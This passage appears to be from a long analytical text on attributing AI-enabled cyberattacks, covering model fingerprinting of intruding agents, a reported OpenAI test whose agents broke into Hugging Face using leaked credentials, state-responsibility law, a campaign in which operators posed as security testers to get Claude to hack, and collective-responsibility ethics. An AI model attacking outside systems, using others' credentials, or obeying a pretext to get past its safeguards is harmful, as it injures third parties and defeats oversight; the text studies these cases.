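AI can also make attackers easier to find, because the provider of a hosted model may have kept the attackers' instructions and the account's registration and payment details. The provider may be able to read the plan for an attack, while the victim sees only its effects. For example, Anthropic learned of the Bangladeshi operator's admission about fake news because the operator had typed it to Claude.

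An open-weight model leaves no such record with its developer. The attacker's own computer or a rented server may hold logs, but investigators have to find that machine first or wait for the attacker to make a mistake. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

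Unlike missing logs, stolen keys point investigators to an innocent party. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked only at the name on the account would have blamed the key's owner, who was also a victim of the gang. To tell the thief from the owner, a provider has to examine what each was doing, as investigators have always had to do with hijacked computers.

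Even good logs can't help a victim who doesn't know which company has them. To help victims find out, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that required an intruding agent to write something, such as a note explaining a system change, before it could get the passwords it was after. Models differ in how they word and organise such notes and in which details they include. The system used these differences, along with any model name the agent gave, to identify the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The writing still gave useful evidence when the researchers told agents to lie about their names.

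Identifying the model doesn't identify the attacker, because many people may use the same one. If the model is hosted, though, investigators at least know whom to ask. The method also needs updating for new releases, because a model's style can change between versions and the writing analysis returns the closest match among the models it already covers.

### The anthrax letters

Investigators often have to start with the harm and guess what sort of person could have caused it. The 2001 anthrax letters show how badly such guesses can go wrong. In September and October, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters referred to the 11 September attacks and praised Allah. Some officials and journalists suspected Iraq, partly because the powder seemed well made.

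In 2007, when the FBI had still not charged anyone, Hammes suggested that the letters might be the first act of fifth-generation war. He attributed such attacks to the spread of cheap biotechnology.

In August 2008 the FBI and the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had killed himself the week before, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. They closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. If they were right, Hammes was correct that one person could do this much damage, but the anthrax letters were poor evidence for his explanation. Ivins had a government laboratory, a government stock of anthrax and many years of experience handling it, so he did not need cheap new technology.

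The FBI's case followed much the same steps as a computer investigation. Scientists found several unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters and looked for the same combination in more than a thousand laboratory samples. The few that matched all traced back to a single flask in Ivins's care. But more than a hundred people could have had access to the flask, so, as with a shared computer, tracing the attack to it was not enough to identify the culprit. To link the flask to a person, investigators relied on other evidence, including Ivins's unusually late hours in the laboratory shortly before the letters were sent. They also proposed that his motive was to rescue a struggling anthrax vaccine programme.

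Investigators had earlier spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill. In 2008 the Justice Department agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million, and then cleared him.

In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a review of the laboratory work. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it as firmly as the Justice Department had suggested. It concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty or assess the rest of the evidence against him. Ivins died before a trial, so no court has tested the case.

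### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had far better records when an intruder entered its systems in July 2026, but it still could not say who was responsible. OpenAI provided the answer. It had been testing its models' hacking abilities and did not know that they had attacked another company. The table is based on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's later technical report.

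| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to AI agents in an internal hacking test, and let the test continue |
| 9–13 July | Detects an intrusion and stops it | Does not know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Announces that an autonomous AI agent system broke in, and says it does not know which model was behind it | |
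| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | Investigates a new alert about its agents, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, reports them, and realises that the two incidents are probably the same |
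| 21 July | | Publicly names its own models as the source |

OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on one of these dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the company's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. Either way, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models five days after Hugging Face's announcement, although Hugging Face had learned of the connection a day earlier.

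During those days, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, and it used AI to reconstruct the attack from them within hours. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. From the reconstruction, Hugging Face learned how the attack had worked, but not whether the attacker was using a hosted model or one that anybody could download, let alone who was giving the orders.

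Most of OpenAI's agents had no accounts of their own on the services they entered, so they used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI's update of 28 July listed four such accounts at four outside services. An investigator who traced the attack through those accounts would have reached four users who had nothing to do with it.

Fingerprinting the model might not have solved the problem either. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and a system that picks the closest match from a set of known models cannot identify one outside that set. It might have identified GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, but that model was on public sale, so investigators could reasonably have suspected one of OpenAI's customers before OpenAI itself.

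The two companies finally made the connection by comparing evidence. The credentials that OpenAI found were the same ones that Hugging Face had recorded as stolen, and both investigations had found the same outside storage account and the name of the same OpenAI server. This conventional method of matching infrastructure worked because each company had part of the evidence and was willing to share it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face for help cancelling the credentials, not to confess, and a criminal gang would have had no reason to ask for that help. OpenAI also controlled most of the records of its own agents' behaviour, so it mattered that it brought in outside experts to check its findings.

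The data that the agents opened offered one good clue to their source. The only customer content among it was in five datasets whose names suggested a connection with the kind of hacking test OpenAI was running. In the account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the test answers. An attacker with that motive is more likely to be taking the test than spying for a government. But Hugging Face published this explanation on 27 July, when it already knew the source and had OpenAI's help. An investigator who began on 13 July with a list of states, gangs and lone hackers could have applied Bayes' rule perfectly and still missed the source, because the rule only compares the explanations on the list.

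The usual steps also fail to lead to a responsible person. OpenAI's staff had set up the test and switched off some of the models' safeguards, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tracing the attack therefore identified a company and its test, but did not settle who should answer for the damage, a question that has since reached the courts.

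Schneier remarked that if the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company, the intrusion would have become an international crisis. The model's origin alone would have been much less reason for a crisis, because anyone in the world can download a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face itself did so to investigate the attack.

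## When a state answers for people outside its own forces

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company, China would not have been legally responsible just because the company was Chinese. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what its officials do, but not its citizens and companies. The exceptions matter in irregular war and hacking because governments that want to avoid blame often work through people who hold no official post.

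The usual statement of the rules is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, treats the most important of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and also breaches one of its obligations. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, for instance, so a state that is plainly behind a theft of secrets can still argue that it broke no rule.

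### Officials, instructions and control

Article 4 covers a state's organs. Whatever a soldier, judge or intelligence officer does in that role is an act of the state, however junior they are. Under Article 7 this remains true when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. In one much-cited case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position and the means that came with it. Without this rule, a government could escape almost any claim by saying its officers had ignored their instructions.

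Under Article 8, what people outside the state's organs do counts as the state's act if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Those last words cause most of the difficulty, because they require a link between the state and the particular act. A ministry that pays a hacker to break into a specific bank has instructed the break-in, but it hasn't if it only pays him a retainer and he robs the bank on his own initiative.

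The leading case on control arose in Nicaragua, where the United States funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government in the 1980s. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, including their abuses of civilians. The Court refused in 1986, ruling that this required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Even financing and equipping the force, selecting its targets and planning its operation as a whole was not enough. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, since arming and training the rebels was itself unlawful.

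The judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this standard too high. They were hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him depended on whether the war in Bosnia was a war between states, and so on how closely Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. In 1999 the judges held that "overall control" was enough, so a court need not find that the state ordered each act. A state has overall control of an armed group if it pays and equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations.

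The tribunal confined the overall control test to organised groups with a hierarchy. For individuals and loose groups, it still required that the state had given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. *Tadić* gives a claimant little advantage where misuse of AI is decentralised, though lawyers usually discuss it as the easier test, because overall control depends on commanders whom a state can supervise, and people who share only a tool have no commanders.

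The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. It decided that those forces were not so completely dependent on Serbia that the law should treat them as a Serbian organ. It then applied the effective control test and found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre. The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it would make states answer for conduct too far removed from their own decisions. But it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, which was the issue in *Tadić*. The International Law Commission had already pointed out that the tribunal in that case was dealing with the guilt of individuals,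 not the responsibility of states.

The Court still held that Serbia had broken a separate duty, under the Genocide Convention, to prevent genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, was aware of the serious risk, and had not shown that it did anything to stop them.

Under the effective control test, a government can supply a violent group generously and avoid responsibility for the group's acts by leaving the details to them. The Court had a serious reason to accept this drawback, since a looser test would hold states responsible for crimes they neither ordered nor wanted. The strict test is also hard for investigators to satisfy, because the evidence on a victim's network seldom shows who gave the orders.

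### Approval after the event

A state can also take responsibility for what private people have already done. Article 11 applies if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

Militants overran the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. A few days earlier, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had called on students to step up their attacks on American interests, and he praised the militants after the seizure. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that neither the general appeal nor the praise made the seizure an act of Iran. On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the hostages would be held until the United States handed over the former shah. This made the occupation an act of Iran from then on, because the state had decided to continue it and use it to put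 pressure on the United States. Iran had already been in breach of its obligations since the first day because it had failed to protect the embassy.

A government must therefore do more than approve of an act to adopt it, but it doesn't have to announce the adoption formally. In 1960 Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and later flew him to Israel. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described them as a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied government involvement. Even if they had been volunteers, Israel could hardly have disowned the kidnapping while it held Eichmann and put him on trial.

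### The duty to stop others

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because every state has a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it without Albania knowing, and it had not warned the ships.

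Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires a state to make a reasonable effort, but does not make the state responsible for the attack itself. A victim who relies on it has to show what the government knew and failed to do, but does not have to identify the attacker. That makes it attractive in hacking cases, where the server is often easier to find than the person using it. But the Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines simply because it controlled the territory. Its reasoning about lookouts also does not apply well to hacking, because a government can watch a narrow strait far more easily than it can watch every rented server in the country. The government's knowledge becomes much easier to prove once the victim has sent it the server's address and asked for help.

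States have agreed on a weaker version for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The norm is voluntary and, read literally, narrower than the rule in *Corfu Channel*. "Internationally wrongful acts" are breaches of obligations that mostly bind states, so private criminals do not normally commit them. A later group explained in 2021 that the norm calls for states to take reasonable steps within their capacity and does not require them to monitor all activity on their territory.

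Governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside the norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that due diligence applies online. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the same position. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced. They argue that a customary rule needs consistent practice by states that believe they are bound, and that states would not have described this one as voluntary if they had believed it bound them. Supporters of the duty reply that *Corfu Channel* laid down a general rule about territory, which needs no fresh proof for each new technology, and that a voluntary norm does not cancel an existing obligation. The supporters' argument is more persuasive as a reading of the 1949 judgment. But several of the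 governments with the most capable hackers reject that argument, and no international court has settled the matter.

In September 2026, three American agencies said that Chinese AI developers had been copying the abilities of American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Even if the claim is true, awareness is not instruction or control, so it does not make the copying an act of China under Article 8. Awareness could support a complaint about due diligence, but only if that duty binds China online and if copying a company's model violates the rights of the United States as a state, which is doubtful.

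### The campaign of November 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic accuses a state much more directly. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work through software they had built around it. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign.

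That division of labour makes no difference to state responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. If the operators were Chinese intelligence officers, China is responsible for what Claude did, even while the officers were away. If they worked for a private contractor, attributing the operation to China requires showing that the state instructed or controlled it. Anthropic called the group "state-sponsored", a term that fits both situations. It would also fit a group that a government only paid and equipped, which under *Nicaragua* is not enough to make the state responsible for the group's acts.

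Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the Chinese link but published no evidence for it. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

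The overlaps are probably the best of these reasons, but outsiders could not check them. A contractor is as likely as a ministry to keep office hours, and it might steal information that a ministry would want and only then look for a buyer.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from American and allied agencies had, by contrast, included detailed indicators. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the report lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and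 research labs. That helped those organisations defend themselves, but the public still could not test an accusation made against a government. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, criticised "accusations made without evidence", which was a fair description of the published report.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. They may instead have wanted the best tool and been careless about the risk. Neither explanation helps establish who they worked for.

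### The Russian-linked group and the students in Changsha

Anthropic published more about the Russian-linked group in its September 2026 report. It named the group's malware, listed indicators of compromise and gave one operator's alias, "JackPoterz". It also described more than 20 targeted organisations and explained how the group had hijacked hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had reported on in July. Other investigators could therefore compare much of the account with what they had seen.

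Yet Anthropic worded this accusation more cautiously than the Chinese one. It said the operator's methods and targets were "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Neither "state-nexus" nor "state-sponsored" is a legal category. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, and if Western governments are right that Midnight Blizzard belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, its members are officers of a state organ, so Article 4 applies and nobody needs to prove that the state controlled them. But the link to the intelligence service comes from those governments, while Anthropic's own evidence mostly concerns what the group did.

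The same report describes a group whose connection to a state is much less clear. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and ran AI agents that gathered military documents of the kind a state would want. Anthropic named no sponsor. The students may have been working for an intelligence service or hoping to impress an employer. They concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be an odd assignment for hackers gathering foreign intelligence. Without evidence that a government instructed or controlled them, their hacking cannot be treated as its act merely because they shared its interests.

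### The volunteer whom a state applauds

Suppose a woman uses an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry's network because she supports her government's war, and her president praises her on television. Her state does not answer for the break-in, because nobody instructed her and praise alone does not make a state responsible. Praise did not make Iran responsible for the hostage-takers' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Her state may still have breached a duty to stop her, if officials knew what she was doing and the duty applies online.

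The result would be different if an official had sent her the ministry's address and asked her to attack it, because she would then have acted on the state's instructions. It would also be different if the intelligence service had learned of the break-in afterwards and told her to keep her access open and pass on whatever she found. The continuing intrusion would then become the state's act, much as the occupation of the embassy became Iran's.

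Attribution would be harder to decide if a government released an AI agent with targets and methods already written into its instructions, and left volunteers to run it on their own computers. Supplying a weapon does not amount to control over its use, as the contras' case showed, but here the state would also supply the orders. A volunteer who only starts the program leaves nearly every decision to the people who wrote the instructions, so there is a good argument that the attack took place on the state's instructions within the meaning of Article 8. That argument fails if the agent comes without targets and the volunteer chooses them.

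### Why a company's accusation has no legal effect

A state becomes responsible when someone whose conduct is attributable to it breaks one of the state's obligations. It is responsible from that moment even if nobody ever finds out, and a false accusation does not make it responsible. Anthropic's statement about China therefore did not change either country's legal position. Anthropic also could not bring a claim under these rules on behalf of the governments whose agencies the group attacked. Those governments would have to bring it themselves, in a court with jurisdiction over China.

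A judge could treat the company's report as evidence, but would want to see the logs and hear from the people who interpreted them. The UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, and that showing an attack came from a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country. A government can also adopt a company's conclusion after checking it against its own intelligence. The government's support gives the accusation more political weight and may come before sanctions or other measures, but the accused state can still dispute the facts.

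### A proposal for three levels of attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a scheme for attributing cyber operations in which AI acts without a person approving each attack. It separates three findings, none of which implies the others:

- Technical attribution establishes, from several independent forensic clues, that a system under a state's control carried out the operation.
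- Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who deployed the system, from a documented authorisation.
- Command attribution establishes that the commander knew or should have known what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use.

They applied the scheme to three well-known operations. They rated technical attribution strong for Stuxnet, which they trace to the United States and Israel, and resolved for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. They rated it weak for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that American agencies say hid in US infrastructure networks for at least five years. On the public record, none of the three met the operational or the command standard.

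Separating these findings is useful, but the operational standard is stricter than the law. Malik and colleagues base it on Article 4, which requires only that a state organ acted, not that anyone produce the order or name the officer who signed it. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya. If the allegations are true, the malware was an act of Russia, even though the operational level is "undocumented" in the scheme. A court that required a deployment record would reward governments for keeping their records secret.

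The command level comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty. This is a different body of law, which deals with the guilt of individual commanders. Malik and colleagues acknowledged one weakness. In the 2004 *Blaškić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal, applying a stricter rule than Article 28, held that knowing of some risk, however low, does not make a commander guilty. An AI system working at machine speed may do its damage before anyone receives a more definite warning. Article 28 also covers only the gravest international crimes, such as war crimes and genocide, so it offers little against ordinary espionage.

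The related paper by Nayak and colleagues proposes treaty language that could weaken existing law. It would make a state responsible for harm done by its autonomous systems, but would excuse the state if the system had scored well enough for human control and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for an officer who exceeds his orders, and it is hard to see why it should be less responsible when it uses a machine. The score is also an unreliable basis for an excuse. Nayak and colleagues gave an imaginary, well-governed system 0.91, above the threshold of 0.875. When they asked three separate instances of a language model to apply the same criteria, the scores fell below the threshold, between 0.80 and 0.82.

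Neither paper would help much with decentralised misuse. Nayak and colleagues left out the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, because the attacker was a criminal affiliate rather than an organ or proxy of any state. The November 2025 campaign may not qualify either, because people chose its targets and their definition requires a system that selects its own. They also say they assume an investigator has already traced the operation to a state, which is often the hardest part in practice.

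The most practical idea in the scheme is an additional, domestic requirement that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation that could harm civilian infrastructure. Someone outside the executive would then hold a record of who approved what. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that only the intelligence committees of the US Congress might lawfully be able to receive such a notice now, and only for some operations. In Britain and Australia, the laws that give the committees access to secrets also limit or prevent their scrutiny of current operations. Even with reform, a foreign victim would not normally see the record, and Malik and colleagues found no Chinese institution with a comparable mandate.

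## How responsibility is divided within a loosely organised group

Even when no state is held responsible for an attack, the people who took part may be, and there can be hundreds of them. Each may have contributed very little to a serious harm, with nobody giving orders. A court may find almost nothing to compensate if it considers one person's act in isolation, but it may make a minor offender pay everyone else's share if it considers only the total harm.

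In a hypothetical case, one person opens an online channel, posts photographs of a teacher and invites others to humiliate her. Twenty members use AI tools to make degrading fake images of her, and 479 people share the images. Of these, 300 share them in the channel, where they can see the campaign. The other 179 find an image elsewhere and pass it on without knowing about the campaign. The teacher loses her job and needs years of treatment, which together cost her $500,000. Another 1,000 people belong to the channel but never post.

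### Would it have happened anyway?

When many officials contribute to a government policy, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and that is now its usual name. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility.

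The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act. The organiser owes the full $500,000 under that test, because there would have been no campaign without the organiser. Nobody else clearly owes anything, because the teacher would have suffered much the same if any one of the 19 other people making images or the 478 others sharing them had not taken part. The teacher therefore gets nothing if the police never find the organiser.

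Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejected the excuse that someone else would have done it. If that excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counted an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been enough to produce it. This test covers everyone who made images bad enough to cost the teacher her job, but not people who only shared them, because no single share would have been enough.

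Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a responsibility void, several people's acts produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the teacher's case looks fragmented, because the organiser chose her as the victim, the makers created the images, and the sharers determined how many people saw them. Identifying who is responsible for each feature does not tell a court how to divide compensation among them.

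### Small parts of a large harm

The simplest way is to divide the loss equally, at $1,000 each. The organiser would then pay no more than someone who forwarded one picture, and the sharers would together pay $479,000. Equal shares also make it cheaper to join a larger mob, since each person would owe only $50 if 10,000 had taken part.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows that dividing credit equally can also lead people to choose the worse option. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four are already going, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If all five go, an equal division credits each with saving twenty lives, so the fifth seems to do more good by joining. But the four would have saved the miners without the fifth, so joining saves nobody else and the ten die.

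Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act makes no difference to the outcome. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, yet both plainly acted wrongly.

Parfit's best-known example extends this to very small effects. In it, a thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that very slightly increases the current in all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. As the New Statesman pointed out, a prosecutor can no longer name a victim whose life a particular torturer made perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers acted just as wrongly as before, provided they knew what they were doing together.

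Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, applied the example to women who receive a constant stream of remarks from strangers in the street. A man who makes one friendly comment may not know about the rest. Sanchez argued that people are to blame only if they know, or reasonably ought to know, that they are causing harm, alone or with others. The 179 outsiders who shared the picture of the teacher have a weaker excuse than that man because, although they did not know about the campaign, they could see that the picture degraded a real person.

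Shrader-Frechette (1987) thought that probabilistic risk assessment handled supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach did. Risk is a natural way to think about sharing, because most shares do nothing and a few are disastrous. If one share in a thousand reaches the teacher's employer and she loses a job worth $200,000, the expected loss from each share is $200. A sharer who did no damage still exposed her to that risk. In practice, though, nobody will know the probability, and by this calculation the share that got her sacked is no worse than the others.

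### Taking part on purpose

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a wrong that a group commits are accountable for what the group does, however little difference they make themselves. One of his examples was the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm.

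In the teacher's case, the organiser and the makers meant to contribute to her humiliation. The 300 who posted in the channel probably did too, although some may only have wanted to amuse a friend. The table shows how differently the three rules treat these people.

| Rule | Organiser | Each of 20 makers | Each of 300 sharers in the channel | Each of 179 sharers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm would not have happened without the act | $500,000 | Nothing that anyone can prove | Nothing that anyone can prove | Nothing that anyone can prove |
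| Equal shares | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Intentional participation | Answerable for the whole | Answerable for the whole | Answerable for the whole, if they meant to join in | Nothing for the campaign |

Intentional participation explains why the makers cannot escape responsibility by pointing to one another. But it seems to give the wrong result in marginal cases. A member who eagerly posted one image that nobody opened is responsible for everything the group did, while an outsider who showed the same image to a million followers is responsible only for that act. Kutz himself treated harms without a common project, such as pollution from millions of cars, as a harder case.

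### People who only watched

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to act together. According to Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, much of the later debate revolves around a case in which passengers in a subway car watch one person attack another and could save the victim together without much danger. Held thought the passengers could be responsible for not acting if any reasonable person would see what to do and the result would clearly be good. If it was obvious only that somebody should do something, they could be responsible for not organising themselves to decide what to do.

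CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applied Held's argument to passengers who did nothing during an assault on a train, and noted that any of them could have called the police. This case is easier than Held's because, if one call is enough, we can blame each passenger for not making it without having to blame the group.

On Held's view, the channel's 1,000 silent members may be responsible too, since they could have reported it. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, shows why that goes too far. Suppose an injured person dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people who did not lift it stands in the same causal relation to the death, including pairs who never heard of the accident. Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. To tie each person to the group's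 conduct, he also proposed that members must see themselves as part of a group that acts as a unit, and that this must help to explain their behaviour.

Schmid put less weight on organisation and argued that strangers can be jointly to blame if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing. On either account, a member who muted the channel on the first day is not to blame. A member who followed the campaign for weeks and could have reported it with two clicks behaved badly, but common-law countries generally impose no duty to rescue strangers, so the teacher would probably have no claim against that person.

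### Civilians who contribute to an unjust war

Philosophers of war disagree about whether small contributions can cost people their right not to be killed. The law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that, morally, people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they wear a uniform. Attacking people who are liable in this sense does not wrong them. He gave the example of the United Fruit Company executives who pressed the American government to bring about the 1954 coup in Guatemala. He still thought the law should protect civilians in general.

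Cécile Fabre, in an article of the same year, questioned the usual distinction between workers who supply an army with guns and those who supply food, since soldiers need both. But she held that most civilians individually contribute too little to be liable to be killed. Seth Lazar replied to McMahan in 2010 that the amount of responsibility required for liability creates a dilemma. If a little is enough, a great many taxpayers and voters become targets. If a lot is required, many soldiers are not liable either, because they too contribute little, and fighting a war justly becomes almost impossible. Helen Frowe was more willing to accept that many civilians who contribute to an unjust war are liable.

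Lazar's objection is serious for any theory that derives liability to be killed from responsibility alone. McMahan returned to small contributions in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, which suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people may be liable to be killed in some cases but not others, depending partly on what other people are doing. For example, killing one torturer out of a thousand would not reduce the victims' pain by an amount they could notice.

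Making the sharers pay is easier to justify than targeting taxpayers, because a claim for money does not depend on their having forfeited anything as important as their lives. Someone who thinks that taxpayers are never legitimate targets can consistently hold that a sharer should pay $500.

### Agreement, help and imitation

Criminal law usually connects people to one another's acts through agreement or deliberate help. In the United States, conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, though the agreement can be unspoken. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a conspirator's convictions for offences that his brother had committed under their shared plan, some of them while the conspirator himself was in prison. Aiding a crime requires no agreement, but the helper has to do something to assist it and intend that it succeed.

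Having the same organiser does not make people parties to the same agreement. In *Kotteakos v. United States*, also from 1946, one broker had arranged fraudulent loans for many borrowers, most of them unconnected to each other. The Court compared the borrowers to the spokes of a wheel without a rim, and reversed convictions that rested on treating them all as one conspiracy. If the teacher's organiser had recruited each maker privately, the makers would resemble those borrowers. But they replied to a public invitation and could see one another's work, so a prosecutor has a better argument that they had a common plan, at least if what they did was a crime. That argument does not extend to the 179 outsiders, who agreed to nothing.

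Civil law has a similar rule, which the Supreme Court of California used to reject one of the claims in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage and made by about 200 companies. Sindell developed a tumour and sued several of the makers, but could not show whose pills her mother had taken. She argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court called this only "parallel or imitative conduct". It contrasted the companies with people who race cars on a public road, among whom a driver who hits nobody may still be liable for encouraging the one who does.

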